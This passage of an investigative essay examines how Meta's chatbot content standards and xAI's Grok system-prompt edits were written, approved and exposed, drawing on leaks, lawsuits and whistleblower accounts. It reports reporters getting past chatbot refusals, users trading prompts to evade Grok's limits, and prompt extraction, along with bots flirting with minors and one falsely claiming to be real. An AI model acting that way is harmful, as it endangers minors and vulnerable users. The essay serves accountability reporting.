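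The quoted ban on describing a child as sexually desirable applies only to children under 13. Unless another passage in the document covered older children, a rater who took the text literally would have had no basis for rejecting the same language about a 14-year-old.

It's also strange that the document had a sample conversation with an eight-year-old, since Meta's chatbots were supposed to be available only from age 13. Senator Ed Markey raised this in a letter to the company. A user who claims to be eight is either underage or pretending to be, so the obvious response would be to end the conversation, but somebody at Meta wrote an answer that continued it.

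### Where the line ran on race

The standards prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", which are traits such as race, religion and disability. The sample prompt asked for a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to Jackson, the acceptable answer made that claim, and the unacceptable one compared Black people to animals.

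A rater would therefore have approved a paragraph that cited supposed test results and concluded that one race was inferior, but rejected the same paragraph if it ended by comparing that race to animals. An answer that explained why the claim is false would presumably have passed too. But the rater had no obvious way to mark the racist version down for being false, since, according to a note elsewhere in the document, Meta had no policy requiring information to be accurate.

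Meta's rules for its human users contain a similar division. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy bans both dehumanizing comparisons and insults, but puts the comparisons in a more severe tier. The milder tier includes insults about intellectual capacity and "unsupported" comparisons of groups' inherent intelligence. The training documents seen by The Intercept forbade a bare claim that white people are more intelligent than Black people, but allowed a similar claim that mentioned a study. So a user who copied the bot's claim into a post might have broken Meta's rules, depending on what counted as support.

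Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta had accepted the passage on race. She considers the legal question unsettled but thinks that producing such material is morally different from hosting it when users post it.

### False information, celebrities and violence

In the document's example of false medical information, a bot could tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), the companion article to Reuters' main investigation, quotes the note on accuracy that accompanied this example.

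The standards also barred definitive medical advice in language such as "I recommend". (Gizmodo's *Meta Told AI to Go Ahead and Be ‘Sensual’ With Kids* mistakenly reports that the bots should use the phrase.) Read literally, these rules together would have led a rater to reject "I recommend surgery" but accept the crystals example.

The rule for living people was stricter. Meta AI could write an article falsely alleging that a member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, but only if it added that the claim was untrue. This is probably because a person can sue for libel, whereas a false statement about cancer treatment damages nobody's reputation. If so, the rule protected Meta better than it protected users, who are in much more danger from bad cancer advice than from gossip about a royal.

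The passages on images were stricter about sex. They covered three requests for sexualized pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. Meta AI was supposed to refuse two of them outright. In response to the third, for a picture of her topless with her hands over her breasts, it could instead produce a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

On violence, the standards accepted a picture of a boy punching a girl in the face as a response to "kids fighting", but not a realistic one of a small girl impaling another. If a user asked for a man disemboweling a woman, the standards let the bot show him threatening her with a chainsaw but not attacking her with it.

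Horwitz also found that the document did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people or from proposing to meet them. He describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mental faculties had declined after a stroke. In March 2025 Big sis Billie, a character Meta had created, repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. A rater reviewing such a conversation would have found nothing in the document against it, though the omission didn't cause the bot to lie to him.

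### Who approved the standards

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the standards. Reuters reported this from the document itself, and Meta confirmed the document was authentic. The approvals are therefore much better established than xAI's claim that its May edit was unauthorized.

Still, the published passages don't show how many people approved the standards, who they were (apart from the chief ethicist's title), or when each passage was added. If someone added the passages on children after the approvals, the approvers never agreed to those passages. Meta did not offer that explanation to Reuters, although it would have helped the company.

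It's also unclear how closely the approvers read the standards. A lawyer, for example, might have checked the passage on the royal family carefully and skimmed the rest. Nobody has reported whether anyone objected to the passages on children before they were approved. Senator Hawley (2025) wrote to Meta the day after the Reuters report to demand every draft and the names of the people who made the decisions.

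### Earlier reports on the bots

Reporters had described the chatbots' behavior well before they saw the standards. According to Zafar, Fast Company magazine reported in February 2025 that chatbots made with Instagram's AI Studio, a tool that lets users build their own characters, could resemble children. One told a user that it was 15. Meta declined to explain why the tool could produce such characters.

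The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), published on April 26, reported the most extensive tests. Over several months, the Journal's reporters held hundreds of conversations using accounts registered to users of different ages. When they started in January, Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play even with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It also did so in the voices of celebrities, including the actor and wrestler John Cena. People familiar with the matter said Meta had assured the celebrities that it would prevent this.

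The bots often refused or tried to change the subject, but the reporters could usually get past this by asking them to return to the earlier scene. Meta called the tests manipulative and "manufactured". That criticism is fair about how often ordinary users would see the same thing, because the reporters were looking for failures. It is weaker against the finding that the safeguards were easy to get around, because Meta's own staff had found the same. One employee wrote that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts "even if you tell the AI you are 13".

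The employee's note also shows that Meta had rules against some of this behavior. The sexually explicit conversations in the Journal's tests went beyond what the standards' passages on children allowed, but the romantic conversations that led up to them did not.

After the Journal shared its findings, Meta restricted explicit conversations in celebrity voices and created a separate version of Meta AI that wouldn't go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers. In the days after the report, 404 Media tried to open AI Studio with several accounts registered to minors and got an error message. The Journal reported that late the previous year, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had approved barring registered teenagers from user-created bots, so the error may have been the result of that earlier decision.

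In a letter of April 29, senators complained about Meta's decision to loosen its content guidelines (U.S. Senate, 2025). On May 27, the attorneys general of South Carolina and other states, 28 offices in all, asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play and whether users under 18 could still access it, and they requested an answer by June 10 (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). ParentsTogether Action, a children's advocacy group, also issued an advisory about the chatbot that spring, according to Common Dreams.

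### Pressure to make the bots less boring

The Journal's sources traced the permissive rules to a complaint from Zuckerberg. In 2023, at the hacker conference Defcon, participants competed to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to get to misbehave than the others, but more boring. Product managers afterward told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for playing it too safe. The company then loosened its limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, according to people familiar with the episode.

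Staff warned that the exemption would give minors access to bots that would engage in sexual fantasy, and adults access to sexualized characters portrayed as children, but Meta went ahead with it. By the fall of 2024, Zuckerberg was asking why the bots needed such strict conversational limits. He told managers that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this.

Safety-minded employees asked for limits on minors' access and on bots that impersonated minors, rather than a full ban on romance, because they thought Zuckerberg would never accept one. The Journal reports that he first vetoed a proposal to restrict companion bots to older teenagers, then approved the ban on teenagers using user-created bots after more senior executives joined the campaign. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. The dispute resumed over a Reuters report in January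 2026, as Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) shows.

Two people gave Horwitz, of Reuters, a similar account. They said that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded product managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and was displeased that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Current and former employees said the standards reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Meta had no comment on Zuckerberg's instructions.

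These accounts support each other less than they seem to. Horwitz wrote the Journal's article and then, after changing employers, the Reuters reports, so some of his sources may be the same people. Most of his sources are anonymous. But the Journal also cites documents from the time as evidence of the decision on teenagers' accounts, and Meta did keep romantic role-play in the product, which fits what the sources described.

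If they're right, the exemption for romantic role-play was an owner-directed change, since Zuckerberg controls Meta. But in the reporting up to August 2025, nobody said that he wrote, read or asked for the passages on children. Someone else may have written them by working out what the general demand for less boring bots would mean for a user in high school.

### Reuters' questions and Meta's deletions

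In early August 2025, Reuters asked Meta about the standards. Within two weeks, Meta removed the passages that allowed bots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children, along with the examples. Those passages had remained in place after the Journal's article, the senators' letter and the questions from 28 attorney general offices. Reuters published its investigation on August 14.

Meta refused to give Reuters the updated document, so the only evidence of the deletions is Meta's own statement. The company did not change other passages that Reuters had pointed out, including those that let bots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults.

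Raters also need a rule against flirtatious answers to a 15-year-old, and deleting a permission doesn't add one. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that its policies already contained such a rule, but outsiders couldn't tell whether raters would find it in the new text without seeing that text. A chatbot that had already learned to flirt could also keep doing so after the deletion. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes further restrictions for teenagers that Meta announced later.

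### Was the rule an error?

Stone told Reuters that the examples and notes "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibit both content that sexualizes children and sexualized role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had inconsistently enforced its ban on such conversations.

Errors do happen in documents like this. After The Intercept published the moderation rules in January, Stone said that Meta had put one example, an insult aimed at a transgender girl, under the wrong label. A writer can easily make that mistake with a single example, because it takes only one wrong word, "Allow" instead of "Remove".

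The passages on children are harder to explain that way. They contained a general rule, matching sample answers for users of different ages, and limits on how far the bot could go. Whoever wrote the limits had distinguished romantic scenes from sexual ones and decided to allow the romantic ones. Correcting a label wouldn't have fixed this, and Meta removed the permission instead.

A better defense would be that the approvers missed the passages. That's plausible in such a long document, though one would normally expect the chief ethicist and the legal department to look first at anything involving children. If they did miss the passages, their approval offered little protection, because they could have missed anything else in the document too.

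It is also possible that the approvers read the passages and saw no conflict with Meta's policies. If they believed that only explicit content "sexualizes" a child, they could approve a love scene with a high school student and still think they were enforcing the ban. Meta's response in April is some evidence for this. After the Journal confronted it with transcripts, the company reconsidered what its chatbot should do with teenagers, including 13-year-olds, and built a version of Meta AI for them that still allowed romance but stopped at kissing, which is close to the line in the standards.

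Stone's remark about uneven enforcement fits only the explicit conversations, which broke the rules. A bot that flirted with a 14-year-old without describing sex was following the standards as written, and so was the contractor who approved its answer, so better enforcement would have produced more such answers.

Most likely, Meta's staff wrote the passages deliberately, to limit a kind of conversation the company had already decided to allow, and Meta called them an error once it had to defend them in public. The approval records could still disprove this, for example by showing that someone added the passages later without permission.

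### Why another approval would not have helped

Meta already had the kind of safeguard that xAI promised after its May edit. Meta's process was more elaborate than the one xAI had described, and involved three departments and an ethicist. As far as is known, nobody bypassed this process, but it still produced the rule.

Reviewers mostly check whether a change fits what they think the company wants. xAI said the South Africa instruction violated its values, so a reviewer who shared those values should have stopped it. At Meta, managers had told staff that the chief executive found the bots too cautious, and the company had chosen to offer romantic role-play. A reviewer who accepted those decisions would have seen the ban on describing sexual actions as the safeguard. A contractor who rejected a love scene written for a high school student would have been applying Meta's standards incorrectly.

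## August 2025 to December 2026: what inquiries, lawsuits and former staff added

When Reuters revealed Meta's standards in August 2025, the public knew almost nothing about who had decided on them or who had edited Grok's prompts. Since then, officials have questioned both companies, New Mexico has made some of Meta's internal messages public, and a former xAI engineer has described in a lawsuit how his supervisor treated safety. This material names many more people, but most of it is allegation. A complaint gives one side's story, and a court may never test it.

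### Meta's new rules for teenagers

At the end of August 2025, about two weeks after the Reuters investigation, Meta announced changes to how it trained its chatbots to deal with teenagers. According to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025), the bots would no longer discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic or sexualized conversations with them, and would refer them to professional help instead. Teenagers also lost access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", and could use only characters meant for education and creativity.

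Raters must now fail an answer in which a bot declares its love to a 15-year-old, which the old standards required them to accept. Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway called the new rules "interim changes" and admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. Andy Stone had earlier called the passages on children an error but stood by the policies themselves.

In September, Business Insider published an excerpt from the guidelines that Meta's contractors were by then using. The guidelines reversed the old wording on children and listed romantic role-play as unacceptable if the user is a minor or asks the bot to play one. They also ruled out advice to minors about intimate physical contact, but allowed the bots to discuss abuse as a subject.

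In August 2025, Meta also hired Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against diversity programs, as a consultant on political bias in its AI. The role was part of the settlement of a lawsuit he had brought after a Meta chatbot falsely said he took part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. The Decoder describes the hire as a sign that Zuckerberg was adapting to the Trump administration, which wanted government contractors to use politically "neutral" models. That may be right, but settling the lawsuit was also a reason to hire him.

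Starbuck is one of the few publicly named people with a say in Meta's chatbot answers, though it's unclear how much. An adviser can suggest test questions or complain about particular answers without having any authority over the rules.

### Questions from Congress, the states and the FTC

Markey wrote to Zuckerberg on September 8, 2025, with more precise questions about the process than Senator Hawley had asked in August. He asked how staff had produced, approved and used the document, how they added examples to it, and what approval an example needed. The last answer could show whether the approvers saw the sample conversations with children or whether someone added them afterward.

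He also asked whether Meta used the standards in red teaming, in which staff or contractors try to make a product misbehave so that the company can fix it. If it did, the permissive passages could also have stopped testers from reporting problems. A tester who got a bot to flirt with a 15-year-old, for example, would have looked up the rule and found the answer acceptable.

Markey also asked what Meta's chatbots do when a user says they are under 13, and whether Meta would stop offering them to minors altogether. He had asked Meta to do that in 2023, and he writes that Meta disregarded the request. He asked for replies by September 29, but a company can legally ignore a senator's letter. It can also legally ignore a warning like the one 44 attorneys general sent to Meta and other AI companies in late August, although attorneys general can follow up with lawsuits.

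The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can compel answers. On September 11, 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. One question was how each company develops and approves its characters, which is close to asking who sets the rules. But the commission uses such orders to study an industry, and they don't accuse the recipients of anything. It also keeps most of the individual answers confidential, so the public may not learn much from the inquiry.

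### The New Mexico messages

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. He obtained some of its internal documents through discovery, the procedure that lets each side in a US lawsuit demand records from the other. On January 26, 2026, a week before the trial, a court filing made public emails and messages about the AI companions Meta had released in early 2024.

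Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes objections from senior staff. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think Meta could defend a product that created romantic characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, who ran global policy until early 2025, worried in an email that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

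These are the first objectors to be named. They were writing about the companion product and didn't mention the written standards in the quoted passages. But the passages show that people responsible for child safety had raised the problem with colleagues more than a year before Reuters asked about it.

Three other documents describe what Zuckerberg wanted.

| Date in 2024 | Document | What it attributes to Zuckerberg |
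|---|---|---|
| February | Message from an employee whose name is redacted | Bots should not have "explicit" conversations with at least younger teens, and adults should not have romances with characters under 18 |
| February 20 | Summary of a meeting | Meta should stress choice and "non-censorship", be "less restrictive than proposed", and let adults have racier conversations |
| March | Messages between two employees | He had rejected parental controls for the chatbots |

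Zuckerberg wrote none of them; in each, someone else reports his views. In the March exchange, the most indirect of them, an employee writes that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group refused, "stating Mark decision". The employee was repeating what managers had said about Zuckerberg. He may well have made the decision, but managers can also use a chief executive's name to end an argument.

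Stone called the filing "cherry-picking" and pointed out that even the selected documents show Zuckerberg asking for limits. The state did choose the messages, and the first one does show him asking for limits, but they are narrow. The restriction for minors covers explicit conversations with "at least younger teens", so a bot could still have a romantic conversation with a 14-year-old if it didn't describe sex. The standards drew nearly the same line. In March, the two employees also mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18.

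This makes it harder to believe that the passages on children were an error. If staff were building romantic bots for minors in early 2024, raters needed rules on which romantic answers to accept, and the standards contained those rules.

The messages also support Jeff Horwitz's earlier reports, based mostly on anonymous sources, that Zuckerberg wanted looser rules. Horwitz wrote the January story too, but its evidence is in a court record that anyone can check. The case that Zuckerberg directed the looser rules is therefore fairly good. There is still no evidence that he saw the sample conversation with the eight-year-old, and none of the messages Reuters quoted shows who wrote that conversation.

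A few days before the filing became public, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions entirely until it had built a new version. This met part of Markey's September request that Meta bar minors from all its AI chatbots, including the ordinary assistant.

### What the New Mexico court decided

The case went to trial twice, on dates given in New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). A jury heard the first trial from February 2 to March 24, 2026, and found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. Judge Bryan Biedscheid held the second trial in May, without a jury, to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole.

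He ruled on August 6 that it had. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that $420 million of the $567 million is for treating young people and the rest is for prevention, screening, referrals and oversight.

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having "romantic or sexualized" interactions with its AI chatbots, as KSL NewsRadio quotes the order, and to stop adults there from using the bots to simulate or discuss a sexualized interaction with a child. These requirements closely match the concerns Sinha, Davis and Clegg had in 2024. The order covers what the bots do, so Meta can't comply merely by rewriting its standards.

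The order may not change much soon. It applies only to children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta has said it will appeal, which Torrez told Source NM could take "months, if not years". He said he would ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime.

The findings that ABC News describes concern endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations, along with child sexual exploitation on the platforms. They do not confirm the state's account of Zuckerberg and the chatbots, since a judge could forbid a kind of conversation without deciding which executive had permitted it.

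New Mexico won a much larger sum from Meta in October 2026, but that was for deceiving Facebook users over privacy (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026).

### Devin Kim's account of xAI

No comparable set of internal messages from xAI has come out. The most detailed account from inside the company is a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on June 9, 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, sets out his case, and everything in it is allegation.

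Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and at first reported directly to Musk. He built a platform called Starfleet Academy, which thousands of workers later used to collect training data and evaluate models. After a promotion in December 2024, he reported to Jimmy Ba, an xAI cofounder. These roles left him well placed to see how xAI trained and tested Grok. The complaint doesn't say that he worked on the system prompt or mention the February and May edits.

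According to Kim, Ba rejected requests for more safety work from both Kim and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. Ba allegedly said that "AI safety is useless" and that AI "will kill us all anyway", and wanted xAI to be the first company to build a superintelligence. Kim also says that when he raised the risk that Grok might help someone make anthrax, Ba indicated that it didn't concern him.

The complaint is much more favorable to Musk. It describes him as expecting xAI to obey the law and carry out appropriate safety testing, and it accuses Ba of not following his directives. It alleges that in August 2025 Ba tried to avoid a test that European Union rules required for Grok Code 1, a programming model, by misrepresenting aspects of the model, and that Musk "ultimately had to intervene".

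Kim alleges that Musk gave sensible orders and one of his deputies ignored them, which is the opposite of what people suspected after the February and May edits. If that is true, Musk's wishes were a poor guide to what xAI did about safety, and a senior manager could delay tests for months.

This picture of Musk calls for some caution because it helps Kim's case. An employee who reports that his boss is disobeying the chief executive is more likely to look like a whistleblower than one who simply disagrees with the chief executive. The complaint is less flattering to Musk elsewhere. It says his stated goal was for the models to reject anything he perceived as "woke", and that he didn't answer when Kim asked for his job back. Musk could easily have wanted both safety tests and a change in Grok's politics.

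### A rival explanation of the July replies

In June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks began studying Grok's political bias and how it treated different racial groups. Because the topic was sensitive at xAI, Kim first got the support of Keiran Paster, a research team leader. Kim says the work showed that Grok had biases that required better training, and that he warned Ba.

The complaint connects this with the MechaHitler replies. Kim says that xAI caused the replies by giving Grok "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" intended to overcome a possible bias in the Grok 4 models. He says the company should have fixed the underlying problem instead of reprogramming Grok.

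xAI blamed instructions too, but said that a code update had revived them by accident. The complaint doesn't quote them, name whoever added them or explain how Kim knows, and he moved to the safety team full time only after the incident. He could even be thinking of the published line about politically incorrect claims. xAI's account of the trigger is more specific and therefore more convincing.

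Kim's version better explains why anyone had written such instructions, which xAI left unexplained. It would also help explain the reply about Jewish film executives, which Grok wrote before the update. The reference to Grok 4 fits Talia Ringer's guess that xAI was already trying out that model on X, but the complaint doesn't state which model @grok was using that day.

Kim says that in or around August 2025 he wrote a report on racial discrimination in the model, sent it to xAI's legal department, and began presenting his findings to several people, including Lily Lim, then the head of legal affairs. Lim's letter assuring members of Congress that the model was designed for neutrality also dates from that August. The complaint's dates are too vague to show whether Kim's findings reached her before she wrote it. If they did, she left an internal warning out of her description of the model,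 at least in the passages that Jewish Insider quoted. Her statement about the design could still be true, since a model designed to be neutral may not turn out that way.

### The firing and the missing reply

On September 12, 2025, Kim updated Musk on the project. According to Kim, Musk said that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric, or scoring guide, that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba couldn't. Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work to the company's leaders the following week.

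On Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim called Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for the firing. Ba had Kim end the call. Hendrycks later told Kim he had argued with Ba again that night, and that Ba kept changing his reasons. The complaint says most of the safety team left xAI after Kim was fired.

The timing supports Kim, but a manager who thought the project was going badly might have wanted to stop it before the demonstration too. Kim has a financial interest in the outcome, since he is asking for damages and says xAI fired him partly to keep his shares from vesting. He also filed the suit three days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks cofounded, so his most important witness is also a close colleague.

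However, the complaint gives dates, names the people who heard his warnings and mentions a written report. If the case reaches discovery, xAI will have to produce that report or explain why it can't.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). TechCrunch asked Ba, who had left xAI earlier in 2026, for comment, according to Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

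Kim repeated his main claims before the New York City Council in October 2026. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that Kim said he had built systems for Grok's training and had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. Kim also said the company had pressured him to bypass safety features. That would be more serious than neglect because it means someone instructed him to do so, but Kang doesn't report who did or which features were involved.

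At the same hearing, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government relations at SpaceX, was asked about Kim's firing and said, "I do not know about that incident." Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters afterward that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. The lawsuit had been public for four months and the international press had covered it, so it would be surprising if a government relations manager had never heard of it. Castillo Madrid may have meant she had no direct knowledge of the dismissal. Either way, the company neither confirmed nor denied what Kim had said about Ba.

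### The rules for Grok's images

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. By January, people were using the tools to make realistic sexualized pictures of women without their consent, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans.

xAI had written some of the relevant rules down and published them. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, reports on suits that Virginia and Oregon filed on November 23, 2026, under their consumer protection laws. The Virginia suit quotes published system prompt materials that told Grok to "assume good intent". They also stated that words such as "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily imply that a person is underage, and they put few restrictions on sexual content.

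A line like that can stop a model from refusing many harmless requests, because 18-year-olds are teenagers and people often call grown women girls. But "teenage" also covers everyone from 13 to 17. If a user asked for a sexualized picture of someone "teenage" and gave no age, these instructions pushed the model toward making it. Wrongly agreeing can produce child sexual abuse material, which is a more serious error than denying an adult user an image.

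The states also object to "spicy mode", a feature of Grok's image models that produces explicit content. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* says that xAI developed the models to include it. Thirty-five attorneys general also wrote to xAI, calling such behavior "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges in his suit that the Musk companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a "lagging product".

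It is still unknown who approved the mode. The defendants are companies, including SpaceX, X and xAI under its new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence. Jones said in a statement that xAI had "allowed Grok's creators to sideline consent", but Rankin reports no allegation that a particular person approved the mode. Both suits draw heavily on published news investigations, so they add less new evidence than the New Mexico filing did. The mode was marketed under its own name, so it can't have been an employee's unapproved change, and nobody at xAI has called it unauthorized.

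xAI's response was to blame users. In its statement on the suits, the company said that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it had acted promptly to tighten protections. Some users did trade prompts for getting around Grok's limits, as the Virginia suit itself says. That defense doesn't cover requests that the instructions already allowed.

The two sides also disagree about how much xAI tightened Grok's restrictions. It first stopped nonpaying users from making or editing images. Virginia says this "simply made that generation profitable". In January X also announced changes meant to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Virginia calls the company's statements about those changes false or misleading, because people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website.

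Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation and a court order against further violations. Its lawyers could quote the instructions because xAI had published them in its prompt materials. Publishing them therefore helped hold the company to account, though only after the damage was done. It also gave other companies a reason to keep their prompts private.

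## How few people each change took, and what exposed it

xAI has put a number on the people behind only one of these changes, the February edit.

| Change | People known to have been needed | Approval | How long it stood | Who noticed | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: the line about sources | One, according to xAI | None, according to xAI, though some reports mention a failed review | Unknown, at most about six days | X users who read the prompt | The edit and the employee's former employer, but no name |
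| May: South Africa | Unknown | None, according to xAI | Several hours, exact length unknown | X users who got off-topic replies | The time of the edit, but not its text or author |
| July: the revived instructions | Unknown | Unknown | A little over 16 hours | X users and, according to xAI, its own staff | The time, the cause and the text, but no names |
| July: the overnight "fix" | Unknown | Musk promised it in public | Unknown | Anyone who read Musk's post and asked again | The promise, but not the edit |
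| Meta's content standards | Unknown | Yes, from legal, policy and engineering staff | Unknown; Meta deleted the passages on children in August 2025 | Reuters, from a copy | That the document was authentic, but not the revised text |

One person could have written any of this text, including the sample conversations in Meta's standards. The cases differed more in how many others had to agree. By Babuschkin's account, nobody else had to approve the February change to Grok, whereas Meta's standards needed approval from staff in three departments. That approval may also have made the passages on children less likely to be corrected later, since an employee who finds an approved rule has less reason to treat it as a mistake. But five cases are too few to establish a pattern.

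Musk has also described working on the prompt himself. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces his July 12 post, in which he complained that it was hard to keep Grok from being either "woke" or MechaHitler and said he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". The post doesn't show whether he typed the edits or told an engineer what to write, or whether anyone reviewed the result. The commits that Neumann and colleagues collected show that xAI added a sentence permitting politically incorrect answers on the same date. This is consistent with Musk's post, but nobody has shown that the sentence came from him.

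### What each route of exposure depends on

The February line came out because users got Grok to reveal its instructions. This works only if the instruction is in text the model can recite and someone asks while it is still there. Outsiders can be sure of the wording only if the company confirms it, which xAI effectively did in February but not in May. Neumann and colleagues report that some companies tell their models to refuse such requests, which makes instructions harder to extract.

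Strange replies exposed the May edit and the July update without anyone having to read a prompt. In an example Platformer quotes from Wired, one user asked Grok about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer and got a discussion of white genocide. Anyone could see that something was wrong with that answer. It also helped that the replies were public, so thousands of people could compare them. A teenager alone with one of Meta's chatbots might not find a flirtatious answer strange, or might not want to show it to anyone.

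A published version history can expose much less noticeable changes. Neumann and colleagues found that, within months, Anthropic's published prompts for Claude went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic versions of it. A novelist affected by the change would have seen only a refusal, and might have blamed the model's character or the wording of the request. Grok's prompt history was also useful in July. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Anyone who wondered why could find the new lines about media bias in that history.

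But few companies offer such a history. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* listed xAI and Anthropic as publishing their prompts and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as offering no transparency about theirs. Anthropic's published updates don't apply to its API and leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. xAI's repository didn't contain the line about offending people that the company blamed in July. A company chooses what goes into its version history, so a published history works best for exposing edits the company is prepared to defend.

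Leaks are more likely to expose approved rules than a lone employee's edit, because approved rules are written down and shared with the staff who follow them. The people who built and trained Meta's chatbots had to be able to consult its standards, though Reuters hasn't said who supplied its copy. If one engineer edits a prompt at night, the only record may be an entry in an internal log that a handful of colleagues can open and may have no reason to check.

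Court disclosure is slow. Meta's staff wrote the messages about AI companions in early 2024, but the public couldn't read them until January 2026. New Mexico had sued over Facebook and Instagram a few weeks before staff wrote most of the messages, so it was partly luck that its lawsuit reached the chatbots. Disclosure also requires that staff put their objections in writing and that a judge let the public see them. Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge overseeing other states' claims against Meta called the number of its requests to seal evidence "shocking" and "ridiculous". A more patient judge might have granted more of them.

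### The changes nobody noticed

The known edits to Grok came to light largely because they were crude or badly aimed. The February instruction named Musk and Trump in text that users could read. The May instruction affected Grok's answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about dogs.

Google had a similar, well-known failure in 2024, when its Gemini image generator drew Vikings, American Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers as Black or brown. *Make The Prompt Public*, an article by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces this to a line in the prompt that asked for "different genders and ethnicities" in every picture of people. The line also told the model not to reveal the guidelines, but that made little difference once the pictures were circulating. If Google had limited the line to pictures of modern offices, far fewer people would have complained.

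The known cases are a poor guide to how often companies make careful edits. As an invented example, suppose a company made 100 of them and outsiders had a 2% chance of discovering each one. They would find two on average, and there is about a 13% chance that they would find none. If the company had made only 20, the chance of finding none would be about 67%. When edits are this hard to detect, a company that made 20 will usually look the same as one that made none, so a clean record is weak evidence that a company made no edits.

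Bad edits are also hard for outsiders to spot, because dozens of innocent ones could explain a change in a chatbot's answers. Platformer reports that the writer Drew Breunig went through a 17,000-word prompt for Claude and found many short passages added after release to fix particular problems. One identified Trump as president, because Claude's training data ended before he took office.

None of this is evidence that xAI made careful edits that went undetected. There is some reason to doubt that it could have changed Grok's overall politics without being noticed. Its published edits in July pushed some of Grok's answers to the left as well as to the right, and after spending hours on the prompt, Musk complained that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. Changing the answers on a single subject is probably much easier.

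In a few cases, people noticed a change on one subject but never found an edit. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok 3 was promoting fringe views about the climate. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler said its answers differed from those of earlier versions. ChatGPT and Gemini, asked the same question, both called climate change an urgent threat. Someone at xAI may have written an instruction about climate, but the new model could also have picked up these views in training, or a general instruction to be skeptical could have produced them. Grok's caution about Musk and misinformation in April 2025 is just as hard to explain. In both cases, a successful edit would look roughly the same from outside as an accident.

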